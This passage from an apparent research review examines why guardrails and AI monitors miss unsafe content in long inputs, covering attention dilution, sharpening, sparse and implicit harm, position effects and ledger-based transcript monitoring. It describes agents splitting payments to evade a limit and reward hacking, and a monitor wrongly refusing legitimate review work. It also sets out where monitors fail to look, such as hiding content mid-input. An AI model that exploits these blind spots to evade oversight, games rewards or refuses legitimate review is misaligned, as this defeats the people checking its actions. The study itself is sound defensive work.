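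The guardrails flagged 24.0% of these inputs even with the needle hidden, so some of the flags on the full inputs may not be responses to the needle either. The 47.8% is higher than the same guardrails' recall in the main test, which was about 40% at 16,384 words and 29% at 32,768, so the three figures are best compared only with one another.

Hiding text may also have side effects that deleting it wouldn't. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) blocked a small model's attention to neutral filler but left the remaining tokens in their original positions. With an input of 32,000 tokens, accuracy on a retrieval task fell by 46 points, but it did not fall when the same filler was left visible. Liu attributes the drop to gaps between visible tokens that were longer than any the model had encountered in training. If the guardrails' inputs had similar gaps, the 70.2% may understate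 the benefit of deleting the filler.

In a second intervention, Chen and colleagues left all the text visible and multiplied the last token's attention to the needle by 2, 4 or 8 in the needle-favouring heads, then rescaled the weights to add up to 1. With a multiplier of 8, a head with 3% of its attention on the needle would end up with 20% on it. Recall rose by 1.5 points with a multiplier of 2, 3.8 points with 4 and 6.4 points with 8. Doing the same to an equal number of random heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

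So attention in these heads affects the verdict, but only modestly. Even the largest multiplier recovered less than a third of what hiding the filler did. One likely reason is that the last token gets some of its information about the needle indirectly, through later tokens that attend to the needle, and filler can interfere with those steps too.

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, found evidence of such indirect interference in five general models. They put about 12 or 100 tokens of irrelevant text before a simple prompt such as "The capital of Germany is", which lowered the logit of the correct answer. Preventing the last token from reading the irrelevant text in the middle layers recovered very little of this loss. Replacing the output of those layers' attention heads with their output from a run without the irrelevant text recovered 41% to 90% of it, so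 the irrelevant text must have affected what the heads read from other tokens.

Direct attention to the irrelevant text still contributed to the lost accuracy. Kukreja and colleagues identified about ten attention heads per model that shifted attention from the question to the irrelevant text. Blocking these heads' attention to that text recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four other tasks. The inputs were short and the questions were ordinary, so these results don't measure either effect in a guardrail reading 30,000 words.

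### Why some filler does no harm

Liu's results are evidence against any simple version of the dilution account. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked for the code. With neutral filler, such as random words, one model with 1.5 billion parameters was right at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. When the filler was similar sentences, some of which gave a different code for the river, accuracy fell to 11–21%.

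Attention was still a much better predictor of failure than length. Across five models and about 126,000 trials of up to 2,048 tokens, attention to the correct sentence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much the model's answer worsened, while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%. But among inputs with no rival code, where the models rarely failed, attention explained at most 10%. Liu, too, describes the evidence as predictive rather than causal.

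Guardrails probably miss needles in harmless encyclopedia text because their task is less specific than answering Liu's question. That question names the river, so the model can look for a nearly exact match, and the right sentence should get a large lead over neutral filler. A guardrail has to look for anything in a list of forbidden categories. It has no particular word to match, so the needle's lead is likely to be smaller, and ordinary filler can dilute it.

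Similar text also affects the two tasks differently. In Liu's test, a rival code leads to a wrong answer, but in monitoring, a second suspicious passage makes an "unsafe" verdict more likely. This may help explain why guardrails did slightly better when the filler was on the same topic as the needle. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the model's safety-related activity high.

Liu also found that, in the model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy hardly fell until the selected heads' attention to the correct sentence dropped to about 0.35, roughly half its level in a short input. Below that threshold, accuracy fell quickly. A similar threshold could explain sudden failures such as WildGuard's between 1,024 and 4,096 words, but WildGuard wasn't one of the six guardrails whose attention Chen and colleagues analysed.

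### Sharpening attention

An operator can't multiply attention to the needle without knowing where it is. Chen and colleagues therefore developed attention-head sharpening, which exaggerates the differences between scores in the needle-favouring heads and leaves all other heads alone. If the needle already has the higher scores, its share of attention rises. The formula for a sharpened head is

Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / (τ√d))

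Here Aᵢⱼ is the attention that token i gives to token j, qᵢ and kⱼ are their query and key, and d is the number of entries in each query or key. The temperature, τ, is normally 1. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every difference between scores, so the lead of 3 in the worked example becomes 6. The needle's share of attention against 32,000 filler tokens then rises from 3% to 39%. Sharpening affects the attention of every token, not just the last, so it may also strengthen some of the indirect routes.

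A very low temperature can backfire. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) warns that it makes attention more sensitive to noise in the scores and can fix attention on a distractor. If one of the 32,000 filler tokens in the worked example had a lead of 4, it would get about 0.2% of the attention at the normal temperature but more than 99% at a temperature of 0.1, leaving almost nothing for the needle. In the guardrails, a temperature of 0.1 was usually worse than 0.3 or 0.5.

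Chen and colleagues combined sharpening with a routing rule. The guardrail first reads the input as usual, and an "unsafe" verdict is final. Otherwise, it may read the input again with sharpened heads. The temperature and the number of sharpened heads depend on the input's length and on whether the input is a prompt or a response.

Across five test sets, this raised the average score of the six guardrails by 12.56 points. That average combines recall for the two sets that contain only attacks with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for the other three. F1 on the Wikipedia test rose from 64.86 to 76.41, and recall on the NINJA attacks rose from 65.00% to 75.17%.

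The gains differ greatly between guardrails:

| Guardrail | Top heads' attention to the needle at 32,768 words | Mean gain from sharpening, in points |
|---|---|---|
| NemotronGuardV3 | 3.2% | 26.76 |
| NemotronGuardV2 | 3.9% | 28.08 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 9.4% | 11.46 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict | 10.9% | 1.56 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 13.6% | 6.21 |
| PolyGuard | 14.7% | 1.29 |

The two guardrails whose top heads give the needle the least attention gain the most, as the dilution account predicts. But these two also gave unreadable answers to long inputs most often in the main test, so some of their gain may come from answers that became readable. The other four gain only 5.1 points on average.

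Sharpening doesn't remove the decline either. At 32,768 words, the best single setting raised average F1 on the Wikipedia test from 40 to 56, which is still below the 83 reached at 256 words without sharpening.

The false positive rate rose from 16.92% to 21.94% on the Wikipedia test but fell on two sets of long responses, from 26.33% to 20.44% and from 24.85% to 15.79%. The drops are surprising because the routing rule never withdraws an "unsafe" verdict. Unreadable answers probably explain them again. An unreadable answer counts as a false positive when the input is safe, and a second reading can correct it.

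The method processed 1.48 to 1.76 times as many tokens as a single reading, with the highest ratio at the longest length. The ratio could be higher in practice. Most of the test inputs were unsafe, and the guardrail didn't need to reread the ones it caught the first time. In ordinary traffic, nearly every input is safe, so the guardrail might have to read almost every long input twice. The operator also needs access to the guardrail's attention, which rules out models available only through another company's service.

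A fixed temperature only delays dilution, because enough filler will overcome any fixed lead in score. Gollapudi and colleagues tried multiplying scores by the logarithm of the number of documents, so that the lead grows with the input. This made no real difference with 1,000 documents, but with 2,500 it raised the share of questions for which the model picked the right document from 43.8% to 49.8%.

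### Do larger models fail in the same way?

All six guardrails in the attention analysis have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and nobody in these studies looked inside a large general model acting as a monitor. Some dilution should occur in any model that uses softmax attention, because it follows from the formula. How much it lowers recall is much harder to predict. A larger model may give needles higher attention scores relative to the surrounding text, or be better at passing information about them through intermediate tokens. A model that reasons in writing can also attend to the input again with each new token.

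The analysis also leaves out gpt-oss-safeguard, the guardrail that long inputs affected least. Its base model, gpt-oss, has an unusual learned constant in the softmax denominator of its attention, which lets a head leave some of its attention unused. Gollapudi and colleagues added a similar constant to their own model and found that it barely helped with large collections of documents, so the constant alone probably doesn't explain why gpt-oss-safeguard holds up so well.

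The best evidence from a large model is a test of Google's Gemini-3-flash by Gollapudi and colleagues. With 500 documents, or about 45,000 tokens, the model picked the right document for 95.0% of questions. That is about the length of the longest inputs in the Wikipedia test, where the smaller guardrails collapsed. With 10,000 documents, its accuracy fell to 16.2%, so a large model can also fail when there is enough competing text. It may not find unsafe needles as well as it found these documents, because each question specified what to look for. Gollapudi and colleagues also saw only the model's answers, so they couldn't tell whether diluted attention caused the failures on longer inputs.

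## Does it matter how sparse, how subtle and where the unsafe content is?

The people running a monitor can't know in advance how much unsafe content an input contains, how explicit it is or where it appears. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) varied these factors one at a time in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*. They found that general language models were more likely to miss harmful sentences when the sentences were sparse or implicit, and usually also when they came late in the input.

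### A test with numbered sentences

The sentences average about 30 tokens and come from three public datasets of social media posts and comments, one each for hate speech, offensive language and toxicity (rudeness or hostility likely to drive people out of a conversation). For each input, Ghorbanpour and Fraser drew harmful and harmless sentences at random, numbered them, and placed them after an instruction that defined the harm. The model had to reply with the numbers of the harmful sentences. The researchers tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. None is a guardrail model, so the results concern small models prompted to act as monitors.

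The inputs were 600, 1,500, 3,000 or 6,000 tokens long, and harmful sentences made up 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of them. Each setting had 128 inputs with different random sentences. Qwen and Mistral, which have larger context windows than Llama, also received inputs of 15,000 and 30,000 tokens.

Even the lowest share is not very sparse. At 5%, an input of 6,000 tokens has about ten harmful sentences among 200, whereas a 100-word needle makes up 0.3% of the longest inputs in the Wikipedia test. (The abstract gives 1% as the lowest share, but the methods section starts at 5%.)

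The test also scores each sentence, while most monitors give one verdict on the whole input. A model that lists only one of ten harmful sentences has still flagged the input. If it had an independent 50% chance of finding each sentence, it would miss all ten in about one input in a thousand. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, but recall per sentence probably still understates how often a model would flag the input. But every input contained harmful sentences, so the test can't measure how often a model would flag an input with none.

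### One sentence at a time

Ghorbanpour and Fraser first gave the models each sentence alone and asked for a yes or no. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Dataset | Harmful share | Recall: Llama | Qwen | Mistral | Precision: Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 38.1 | 89.1 | 70.5 | 90.0 | 47.8 | 58.6 | 49.0 |
| Offensive language | 33.2 | 89.4 | 77.3 | 84.5 | 43.3 | 54.7 | 47.7 |
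| Toxicity | 10.8 | 98.4 | 94.5 | 97.5 | 28.4 | 47.3 | 28.5 |

The models recognise 94% to 98% of toxic sentences in isolation, so if they miss many in a long input, it can't be because they are unable to recognise toxicity. The published figures imply that they also wrongly flag many harmless sentences, about 30% of those in the toxicity dataset for Llama and about 13% for Qwen. Precision looks especially poor on this dataset because toxic sentences are rare in it. With equal numbers of toxic and harmless sentences, Llama's precision rises from 28% to 76%, while its recall hardly changes.

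Ghorbanpour and Fraser use "PPV" to mean "predicted prevalence value", the share of sentences that a model labels harmful. The abbreviation normally stands for positive predictive value, which is another name for precision. Llama's PPV of 71% on hate speech therefore means that it flagged 71% of all sentences. Its precision was 48%.

### Sparse harm

At every input length, recall rose as the share of harmful sentences increased from 5% to 50%. This partly fills a gap in the Wikipedia test, where a tiny needle share nearly always meant a long input. Comparing different shares at the same length shows that sparsity matters independently of length. However, a higher share also means more harmful sentences, which may help to reveal one another. For example, a model that has just read ten insults may recognise the eleventh more easily.

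In the original paper's results, both recall and precision keep improving as the harmful share of the input rises to 50%. Only macro-F1 stalls or dips after 25%, mostly in longer inputs and on the toxicity dataset. According to the abstract, however, performance peaks when a quarter of the input is harmful and declines when harmful content is "very sparse or dominant". A revised version, *On the Sensitivity of Instruction-tuned LLMs to Harmful Sentences in Long Inputs* (2025), also describes sensitivity as peaking at moderate levels.

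Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding harmful sentences and one for recognising harmless ones. It can fall while detection of harm improves, as in this invented example with 400 sentences:

| | 25% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentences found | 60 of 100 | 140 of 200 |
| Harmless sentences wrongly flagged | 45 of 300 | 70 of 200 |
| Recall | 60% | 70% |
| Precision | 57% | 67% |
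| Macro-F1 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The invented model finds more of the harm in the second column, but its false positive rate rises from 15% to 35%, which lowers the score for harmless sentences. Ghorbanpour and Fraser explain their own results the same way. An operator worried about missed harm can ignore the peak, because harm gets harder to find as it gets sparser across the whole range Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested.

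A second experiment kept the number of harmful sentences constant and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200 sentences. Recall fell in all three models. Each added sentence also makes the input longer, so the experiment doesn't quite isolate the effect of dilution, although the paper argues that it does. The results at fixed length are better evidence of that effect. Precision also fell, but adding harmless sentences would have lowered it even if the models' error rates had stayed the same. Mistral was slightly more stable as inputs grew, while Qwen had better recall on short inputs.

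The share of harmful content had the same effect at 15,000 and 30,000 tokens. A 5% share of the longest inputs is still about 50 or more harmful sentences, so these results are weak evidence of how reliably monitors find a single harmful line in a long transcript.

When the models read lists, they flagged roughly the right number of sentences but often the wrong ones. Llama flagged nearly twice as many sentences as it should have when it read hate speech and harmless sentences one at a time, but in a list, the share it flagged was close to the true share. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a list helps a model estimate how many sentences are harmful without giving it enough evidence to tell which. Recall was lower in lists than for single sentences, but precision was sometimes higher in inputs of 600 and 1,500 tokens. The models may therefore have missed some harmful sentences because they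 applied a stricter threshold, not because they couldn't notice them. Recall may also have fallen partly because the task changed from answering yes or no to writing a list.

### Subtle harm

Explicit harm has obvious signs, such as slurs and insults, while implicit harm has to be inferred. The instruction for hate speech includes the example "They must stay in the middle east where they belong", which contains no insulting word. Implicit sentences make up about 87% of the hate speech in the first dataset and about a third of the harmful sentences in the other two.

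Models miss more harmful sentences when the harm is subtle, even with no filler around them. The table shows the percentage of harmful sentences each model recognised when it read them one at a time.

| Dataset | Type | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Explicit | 95.9 | 88.5 | 97.7 |
| | Implicit | 87.7 | 68.6 | 88.6 |
| Offensive language | Explicit | 94.0 | 86.6 | 90.5 |
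| | Implicit | 80.6 | 59.1 | 72.4 |
| Toxicity | Explicit | 99.5 | 98.2 | 98.8 |
| | Implicit | 96.6 | 87.9 | 95.1 |

Qwen misses two in five implicitly offensive sentences even when they appear with no surrounding text. It also raises the fewest false alarms of the three models, so part of its weakness on implicit harm probably comes from a stricter threshold for flagging content.

All three models also recognised explicit harm more reliably than implicit harm in inputs of 1,500 tokens, a quarter of them harmful. Ghorbanpour and Fraser didn't repeat this comparison at other lengths, so their results don't show whether filler hurts detection of implicit harm more. The analysis of guardrails' margins suggests it does, because implicit harm probably starts with a smaller margin.

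These implicit sentences are still fairly easy to detect compared with other subtle harm, because each one is harmful by itself. A transcript can also contain harm that a reader can recognize only by connecting distant events.

### The beginning, the middle and the end

Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested position by putting all the harmful sentences in the first, middle or last third of a 1,500-token input. Recall was highest for the first third and lowest for the last, except that Mistral did slightly better on the middle third than on the first in two datasets. Ghorbanpour and Fraser attribute this exception to sliding-window attention, which limits each token to a fixed number of preceding tokens. That seems unlikely, because the window in the original Mistral 7B was 4,096 tokens, longer than these inputs.

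Chen and colleagues, however, compared five needle positions in the Wikipedia test and found that guardrails caught needles at the very beginning or end of prompts more often than needles in between. The gap grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384. In responses, it grew from almost nothing to 18 points, and only needles at the beginning were found clearly more often.

| Position | Ghorbanpour and Fraser | Chen and colleagues, prompts | Chen and colleagues, responses |
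|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | Usually best | Good | Best |
| Middle | Usually second | Worst | Poor |
| End | Worst | Good up to 16,384 words | Poor |

The two studies' results agree for needles at the beginning of a prompt but differ for needles at the end. Even in the Wikipedia test, detection at the end was unreliable. Recall there fell from 55% to 31% when prompts grew from 16,384 to 32,768 words. Unreadable answers also became common at that length, which may explain some of the fall.

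Several differences between the tests could explain the disagreement. Ghorbanpour and Fraser put all the harmful sentences, which made up a quarter of the input, in one third of it. About three in four sentences in that third were therefore harmful, far more than in a test with a single harmful sentence. Their models also had to list the harmful sentences in ascending order, so a model that stopped its list too early would miss those nearest the end. A guardrail that gives a single verdict can't fail in this way. Chen and colleagues attribute their pattern to the template around the text. They think guardrails check both ends of a user's message for instructions, but mainly the start of a response for signs of danger.

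Position affects some guardrails much more than others. In inputs of 8,192 and 16,384 words, NemotronReasoning found unsafe content at the start or end 44 percentage points more often than in the middle, and the gap was 38 points for both GuardReasoner and YuFeng-XGuard. gpt-oss-safeguard and PolyGuard performed well across positions, while WildGuard and ShieldGemma missed nearly all the unsafe content at every position.

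Research on ordinary retrieval is also mixed on whether position matters. The best-known finding, usually called "lost in the middle", is that models use information in the middle of a long input less reliably. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, models answered questions about words and paragraphs best when the answer was near either end. But when they had to fill in a missing sentence, most did best when it was in the middle of the document, apparently by relying on shared words and simple connectives. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a report from a company that makes retrieval software, tested 11 positions in its own needle test and found that position had no notable effect.

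Cutting out the middle of long inputs would be a mistake. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that a model may use the middle badly and still need what is there. A monitor that detects unsafe content poorly in the middle would then miss all of it, and an attacker who learned of the rule would know where to hide a request.

### What retrieval research adds

Chroma tested 18 models in July 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Much stronger models have since replaced them, but the experiments are still useful because Chroma kept the question the same and changed only the irrelevant text around the answer.

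In one experiment, Chroma wrote eight needles for each question, some closer to the question's wording than others. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate. In short inputs, the better models could answer even when the needle matched the question only loosely. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for the loosely matched needles than for the close ones. The margins predict the same pattern for implicit harm, though similarity to a question is only a rough stand-in for how openly harmful a sentence is.

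Chroma also added near misses, such as writing advice from a college professor. One lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. The general topic had a less consistent effect. In a collection of essays, models found a needle more easily when its topic differed from that of the essays, but in a collection of scientific papers the topic made little difference. In the Wikipedia test, filler on the same topic as the needle raised average recall by 2 to 4 points. Among the guardrails, gpt-oss-safeguard was the only exception.

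All 18 models that Chroma tested did better when the filler sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays. If the same is true of harmful content, Ghorbanpour and Fraser's random lists may be easier for models than real documents of the same length. They acknowledge this possibility, since the models they tested never had to follow harm through a narrative.

Newer models still lose accuracy in long inputs. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on a range of long-input tasks. Between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, most models lost roughly the same number of points each time the length doubled, much as the guardrails did on average. Models that reason before answering scored higher on average at every length.

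*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on documents of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median loss at the longer length was 10.4 points, though one model lost nothing. Larger models did not always do better. One with 405 billion parameters dropped from 12th place to 17th, behind several far smaller models. Most models also became more likely to invent answers about things not in the documents, with GLM 4.5 Air's rate rising from 3% to 12%. An invented answer is loosely comparable to a monitor's false alarm, but false alarms hardly changed on average in the Wikipedia test, so question-answering results are an imperfect guide to monitoring.

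### Why a stated fact is easier to find

High scores on needle tests are weak evidence of reliable monitoring, partly because the usual needle is so conspicuous. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) discusses a popular version that hides a sentence about a "special magic number" in unrelated text. In inputs of 500 tokens, all 24 model configurations scored at least 99.4%. Some were linear models, which compress what they read into a fixed-size memory instead of attending to every earlier token. Two of them scored 100% on one version of the test at 8,000 tokens, twice the length they had trained on. Yet the linear models scored lower on another recall test at every length. According to the paper, the artificial sentence stands out so sharply that it gives any model a strong signal to keep it.

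In the usual needle test, the question and the needle also share words. Chroma gives an example from another benchmark, NoLiMa, in which they don't. To work out which character has been to Helsinki from a sentence about someone who lives next to the Kiasma museum, the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Monitoring often requires this kind of inference. A policy against fraud may share no important words with a request for a friendly email in which a bank asks its customers to confirm their details.

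A monitor can stop once it finds one unsafe passage, but a "safe" verdict is correct only if every passage is harmless. Jain and Velingker (2026) tested a similar difference in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, using lists of random letter strings, each list about 128,000 tokens long. They asked models for either one run of strings that met certain conditions or all such runs. Each list contained exactly one such run, so the correct answer was the same. Most models were much less accurate when asked for all runs, but Claude Opus 4.6 was considerably more accurate.

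An open-ended search is even harder when the irrelevant text closely resembles the relevant text. Sileo (2026), in *Logic Haystacks*, asked models to find the evidence for contradictions in simple English text made up of such similar sentences. Performance was already breaking down at 128 sentences, or roughly 1,600 tokens. A monitor has a similar problem with masked content, such as the security student's question about a neighbour's router.

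This comparison between retrieval and monitoring is indirect, because none of these studies tested the same model on both tasks with the same long inputs. Some harmful content may be easier to find than an ordinary fact. For example, a slur stands out in an encyclopedia article, and guardrail models have been trained on many examples of such language.

Judging harm is also less certain than checking a fact, even in a single sentence. Qwen wrongly flagged 13% of harmless sentences when it judged them one at a time. At the same rate, a list of 200 would produce about 26 false alarms. A model can avoid most of these by requiring stronger evidence before flagging a sentence, but it will then miss more of the implicit harm.

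## What if the harm shows only when distant events are connected?

An agent that makes three payments of $3,100 may be doing nothing wrong, but if its instructions forbid a single transfer of $9,500, the payments look like a way around the rule. To notice this, a monitor has to find all three payments, connect them and compare them with the limit. The needles in the Wikipedia test were easier in this respect because each one was harmful by itself.

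Evidence of misbehaviour by agents is often spread out like this. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives agents machine-learning tasks with tempting shortcuts, and two language models judge whether an agent took one (reward hacking). In the 681 runs where both judges found reward hacking, the steps they cited covered a median of 31.2% of the interaction. In one type of task, the judges never found the evidence in the submitted code alone, and the median was 52.3%. Some of the cited steps may have been supporting detail, so a monitor might need fewer.

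### Four kinds of bad payment

Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested whether monitors can make such connections in long transcripts. They started with harmless transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark for monitoring agents. The agent reads a woman's emails, works out how much she owes each of her friends, and pays them. Yang and colleagues then added misbehaviour of four kinds:

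| Test | What the agent does wrong |
|---|---|
| Wrong payee | Pays an email address one letter different from the one the user gave |
| Confused role | Pays Olivia when the user asked it to pay the logistics lead, whom a file identifies as Jake |
| Split payment | Makes three payments of $3,100, with harmless messages in between, to avoid one prohibited transfer of $9,500 |
| Broken spending rule | Spends $500 from the dining budget when the user allowed only resort spending |

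The original transcripts were mostly 20,000 to 30,000 tokens long. Yang and colleagues made longer ones, some with more than 50,000 tokens, by inserting extra searches of emails and files. They put the misbehaviour at the beginning, middle or end and generated 20 transcripts for each combination of position and length range. They paired each transcript with a harmless one that differed only in the misbehaviour.

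The monitors were seven Claude models, from versions 3.5 to 4.5. They received the agent's tool calls and their results, but not its private reasoning. They gave each transcript a suspicion score from 1 to 5.

### The suspicion gap

Yang and colleagues measure success by the suspicion gap:

suspicion gap = mean score of harmful transcripts − mean score of harmless transcripts

Suppose a monitor gives short harmful transcripts an average of 4.0 and their harmless partners 1.5, a gap of 2.5. If the averages for long transcripts are 3.5 and 3.4, the gap is only 0.1. A threshold of 3 would then probably flag most transcripts of both kinds, and a threshold of 4 would miss most of the harmful ones. (These numbers are invented.)

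The gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to nearly zero in transcripts over 50,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues report that beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors even gave harmless transcripts higher scores than harmful ones, and they call this paranoia. The gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell most steeply for the wrong payee and the split payment. It was small at every length for the confused role and the broken spending rule, so length can't be the main reason the monitor failed there.

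Most guardrails in the Wikipedia test flagged fewer inputs, both harmful and harmless, as the inputs grew longer, whereas these monitors rated longer harmless transcripts as more suspicious.

The filler may explain the difference. The monitor's instructions include a scorecard that assigns a 4 to "information gathering that serves no apparent purpose for the main task", which describes extra searches of unrelated emails and files well. But the instructions also state that it is never suspicious for the agent to look at information available to it. The monitor therefore had contradictory advice, and each added search gave it another reason for suspicion. A monitor might be less suspicious of a transcript that was long because the agent had a lot of relevant work to do.

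Yang and colleagues measured how much the longer transcripts differed from the originals. In the wrong-payee test, their measure of the difference in tool use was 0.18 for transcripts of 20,000 to 30,000 tokens and 1.12 for those above 50,000. Tool use changed in much the same way in the confused-role and spending-rule tests. The results of these three tests therefore can't separate the effect of length from that of the agent's odd behaviour.

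Tool use hardly changed in the split-payment test, yet the gap collapsed there too, which suggests that length or scattered evidence also matters. Added events supposedly make up only 6% of the tokens in this test's longest transcripts, which is puzzling because that is too little to lengthen a transcript of 20,000 to 30,000 tokens to more than 50,000.

Yang and colleagues prefer the suspicion gap to ROC-AUC because they think ROC-AUC doesn't capture paranoia. This is only partly convincing. ROC-AUC does capture some paranoia, since it would fall to about 0.5 if harmless transcripts scored as high as harmful ones. Both measures also miss some. If every score rose by one point, neither would change, even though an operator with a fixed threshold would get more false alarms. The average score of harmless transcripts is a more direct sign of paranoia than either measure.

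Some monitors refused to give a score. In the split-payment test, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused every transcript of up to 40,000 tokens, 80% of those between 40,000 and 50,000, and 86.7% of the longest. Yang and colleagues think it mistook the request to review the payments for a request to help launder money. Length didn't cause the refusals, since they were most common in the shorter transcripts. An operator could treat each refusal as an alarm, but that would help only if the monitor rarely refused harmless transcripts. Yang and colleagues don't report a separate refusal rate for harmless transcripts.

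### A ledger of facts

To fix this, they divide the work between two models. The first reads the whole transcript and extracts a short ledger of relevant facts. Its instructions describe it as a log parser or a data validator and don't mention suspicion. The second model receives only the ledger and gives the suspicion score. For the split payment, the ledger lists the category of the repeated payments, how many there were, and each recipient and amount.

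With the ledger, Sonnet 4.5's suspicion gap stayed above 1.5 on most tests, even in transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens. All seven models improved on the spending-rule test, but Claude Haiku 3.5, the weakest, gained little on the tests that needed more complex reasoning. These results are more mixed than the abstract, which describes the recovery as applying to all the models.

The second model never sees the filler, so its task is much easier than an ordinary monitor's. But the first model still has to read everything, so a shorter input can't be the only reason the ledger works. The ledger probably helps mainly because the first model is told to look for something specific. It must verify the recipient in the wrong-payee test, and quote the user's restriction and check whether the agent obeyed it in the spending-rule test.

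Three of the four sets of instructions also ask the first model for a verdict of "pass" or "fail". The second model's scorecard then assigns a 1 to a pass and a 4 or 5 to a fail, so the second model often has little left to decide. The ordinary monitor instead had to look for anything that might concern the user. Asking a single monitor the same specific question would be a fairer comparison, and would help show whether the benefit comes from using two models or from telling one of them what to check.

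The ledger prevented refusals, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its neutral wording. But the first model's instructions also state that the transcript is synthetic and that a person generated it for testing. An operator couldn't honestly include that statement for real traffic, and some of the refusals might return without it.

Neutral wording can also remove the signs of harm. The split-payment ledger is the only one without a pass or fail verdict, and it has no field for the limit the agent was trying to avoid. The second model receives a list of similar payments, which may look like ordinary bills. Yang and colleagues found that the model sometimes gave low scores as a result. Adding a field for relevant limits might fix this case.

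A broader record could reduce the risk of leaving out something important. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a format that groups an agent's actions by task, shows the evidence beside each action, and keeps the original order and any explicit references between tasks. A monitor could then see a rule next to the action that broke it, even if they were thousands of tokens apart in the transcript. However, this record is longer than a ledger with four fields.

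### How much can one transcript reveal?

A ledger can't recover evidence that isn't in the transcript. Xu gives an upper limit on the balanced accuracy that any monitor, however capable, can reach from a single transcript. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless transcripts that the monitor doesn't flag, so guessing gives 50%.

Let P₀ be the probability distribution of transcripts from harmless runs and P₁ the distribution from harmful ones. The total variation distance, TV, measures how different they are:

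TV = the largest value of P₀(A) − P₁(A) over all sets of transcripts A

TV is 0 if the two kinds of run produce the same transcripts equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same transcript. The limit is

balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2

The proof takes only a few steps. Let A be the set of transcripts that a monitor approves. The monitor passes a share P₀(A) of the harmless transcripts and flags a share 1 − P₁(A) of the harmful ones, so its balanced accuracy is

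½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)]

By definition, P₀(A) − P₁(A) can't exceed TV, which gives the limit. A monitor that decides partly at random can't beat this limit either, because its balanced accuracy is an average over monitors that don't use chance.

As an invented example, suppose the only clue in a transcript is how often an agent tries again after a service denies it access:

| Attempts after a refusal | Harmless runs | Harmful runs |
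|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% |
| One | 30% | 30% |
| Several | 10% | 50% |

The difference is largest for the set "none", where P₀ exceeds P₁ by 0.4. TV is therefore 0.4, and no monitor's average of recall and the share of harmless transcripts passed can exceed 70%. A monitor that flags only "several" reaches this limit, with 50% recall and 90% of harmless transcripts passed. Flagging "one" as well raises recall to 80% but lowers the share passed to 60%, so the average is still 70%.

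Xu acknowledges that the inequality is a standard result. Here it helps separate a monitor's mistakes from missing evidence. In the Wikipedia test, for example, filler doesn't lower the limit as long as a perfect reader could still tell the needle from the filler. The guardrails therefore lose recall because they fail to use evidence that is still there.

### Evidence that monitors fail to use

To measure that kind of failure, Xu built a test in which the TV is known exactly. The monitor must again decide whether a service has shown one customer's data to another. At a TV of 0, the leaked value is as plausible as the correct one, such as another delivery address, so the monitor can only guess. At a TV of 1, the leaked value is of the wrong kind, such as the blood type in "your delivery address is O+", so a 20-line program can find every leak by checking whether the value belongs to the right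 list.

Nine language models averaged 60.9% at a TV of 1, where 100% was attainable, and the best reached 70%. Xu found no clear relationship between a model's general capability and its shortfall, though with nine models only a very strong relationship would have shown up.

Telling the monitor what to check helped far more than choosing a different model. Xu added a rule to check whether the value was of the right kind for the field, and average balanced accuracy across seven models rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. At a TV of 0, accuracy stayed at chance, as it should, because the evidence was missing.

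This supports the explanation that Yang and colleagues' ledger works largely by naming what to check, but only indirectly, because these transcripts were just two lines long. Besides directing the monitor's attention, Xu's rule stated that a value of the wrong kind came from another customer's data and that the monitor should block it. Without the rule, a sensible reader might take a blood type in the address field for a harmless software error. Reasoning in writing might also have helped the monitors notice the mismatch, but the 40-token limit on their answers prevented it.

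### Comparing two runs

Xu tested which kinds of additional information help a monitor when one transcript isn't enough to decide. The test used the hardest version of the task, where the leaked value looks entirely plausible. The table gives average balanced accuracy in per cent.

| Information available | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5 | 50.4 |
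| A second run with the other customer's data changed | 65.8 | 90.0 |
| The customer's correct value | 68.2 | 100.0 |

When the monitor had a single transcript and a rule, Xu told it to imagine the second run and compare the two. This didn't help. The imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, mostly because the models repeated the value they had already seen. More reasoning doesn't replace a second run when the answer depends on a fact the monitor doesn't have.

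Without the rule, a second run helps less in longer transcripts. At 16 turns, monitors with both runs but no rule averaged 55.9%, while those with the rule averaged 86.3%. The accuracy of the two monitors described earlier still collapsed by 64 turns, even with the rule.

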